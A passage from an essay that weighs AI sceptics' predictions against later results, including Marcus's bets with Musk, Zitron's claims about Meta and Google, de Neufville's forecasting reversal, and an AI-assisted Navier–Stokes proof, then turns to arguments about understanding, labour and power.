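Marcus was right to doubt Elon Musk's April 2024 prediction that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars that it wouldn't happen, but Musk didn't respond. In March 2026, after the deadline had passed, the ARC Prize Foundation launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and reported that leading models still scored under 1% on its games, all of which people could solve. On August 31, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman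 level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) doubts this forecast too and offers another bet. He also says that AI has solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he set at the end of 2024, though an independent judge's assessment would be more convincing than his own.

In a talk in November 2024, Ed Zitron, a widely read sceptic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* compares these claims with the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 to $201 billion, and its operating profit rose by 20% to $83 billion. Revenue at Google's parent company grew by 15%. Zitron was wrong about the companies, but their growth doesn't prove that their AI products work, because a company can earn more from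 advertising while wasting money on AI.

A critic can also be right at first and out of date a year later. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably true then but that AI is now close. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a leading forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, so he has an interest in the new conclusion, but the tournament's rankings are public. Because his original claim named a task and a standard of comparison, he could easily see when it was out of date.

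In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have treated an AI solution to a Millennium problem as a reason to panic. Now, he complains, many sceptics respond to each such result by claiming that nobody ever doubted it and naming a harder one. A harder test is sometimes justified, for example when a model passed the last one by memorising the answers. But someone who wrongly predicted that AI couldn't pass the first test should admit the mistake before setting the next.

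None of these predictions came from Bender, Gebru or their close colleagues, so they deserve neither blame for the misses nor credit for Marcus's success.

### What stronger models don't refute

The Navier–Stokes proof refutes one version of Bender and Gebru's comparison of language models to parrots, which repeat speech without understanding it. If "without understanding" means that a model can only rearrange what people have already written, and so can't help to prove a major new theorem, the claim is false. De Neufville had similarly thought that models weren't good at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge, but he gave up this view because of their results in mathematics. If "without understanding" instead means that a model has no experience of the world and means nothing by its words, no proof can refute the claim, since a proof would be just as valid either way. Critics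 can still make this second claim, but they can't use it to predict that models will fail at a particular task.

People may also lose some of their own understanding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that some mathematicians were excited, while others worried that AI would weaken human understanding and effort. A computer-checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why, and they don't learn that from a proof nobody understands.

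Complaints about labour don't depend on what a model can do. If a company underpaid the people who labelled its training data, a better model doesn't change what the company owed them. Predictions about jobs are different because evidence can refute them, but so far it doesn't strongly support either side. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but it hasn't had the large effects on overall employment that some people feared.

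Arguments about power become stronger as models improve, because it matters more who controls them. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wasn't available to the public, and few university departments could pay for 10,000 agents. Buckmaster depended on OpenAI's software for his research while OpenAI was working on a related problem. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, the company offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result but would not invite Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.
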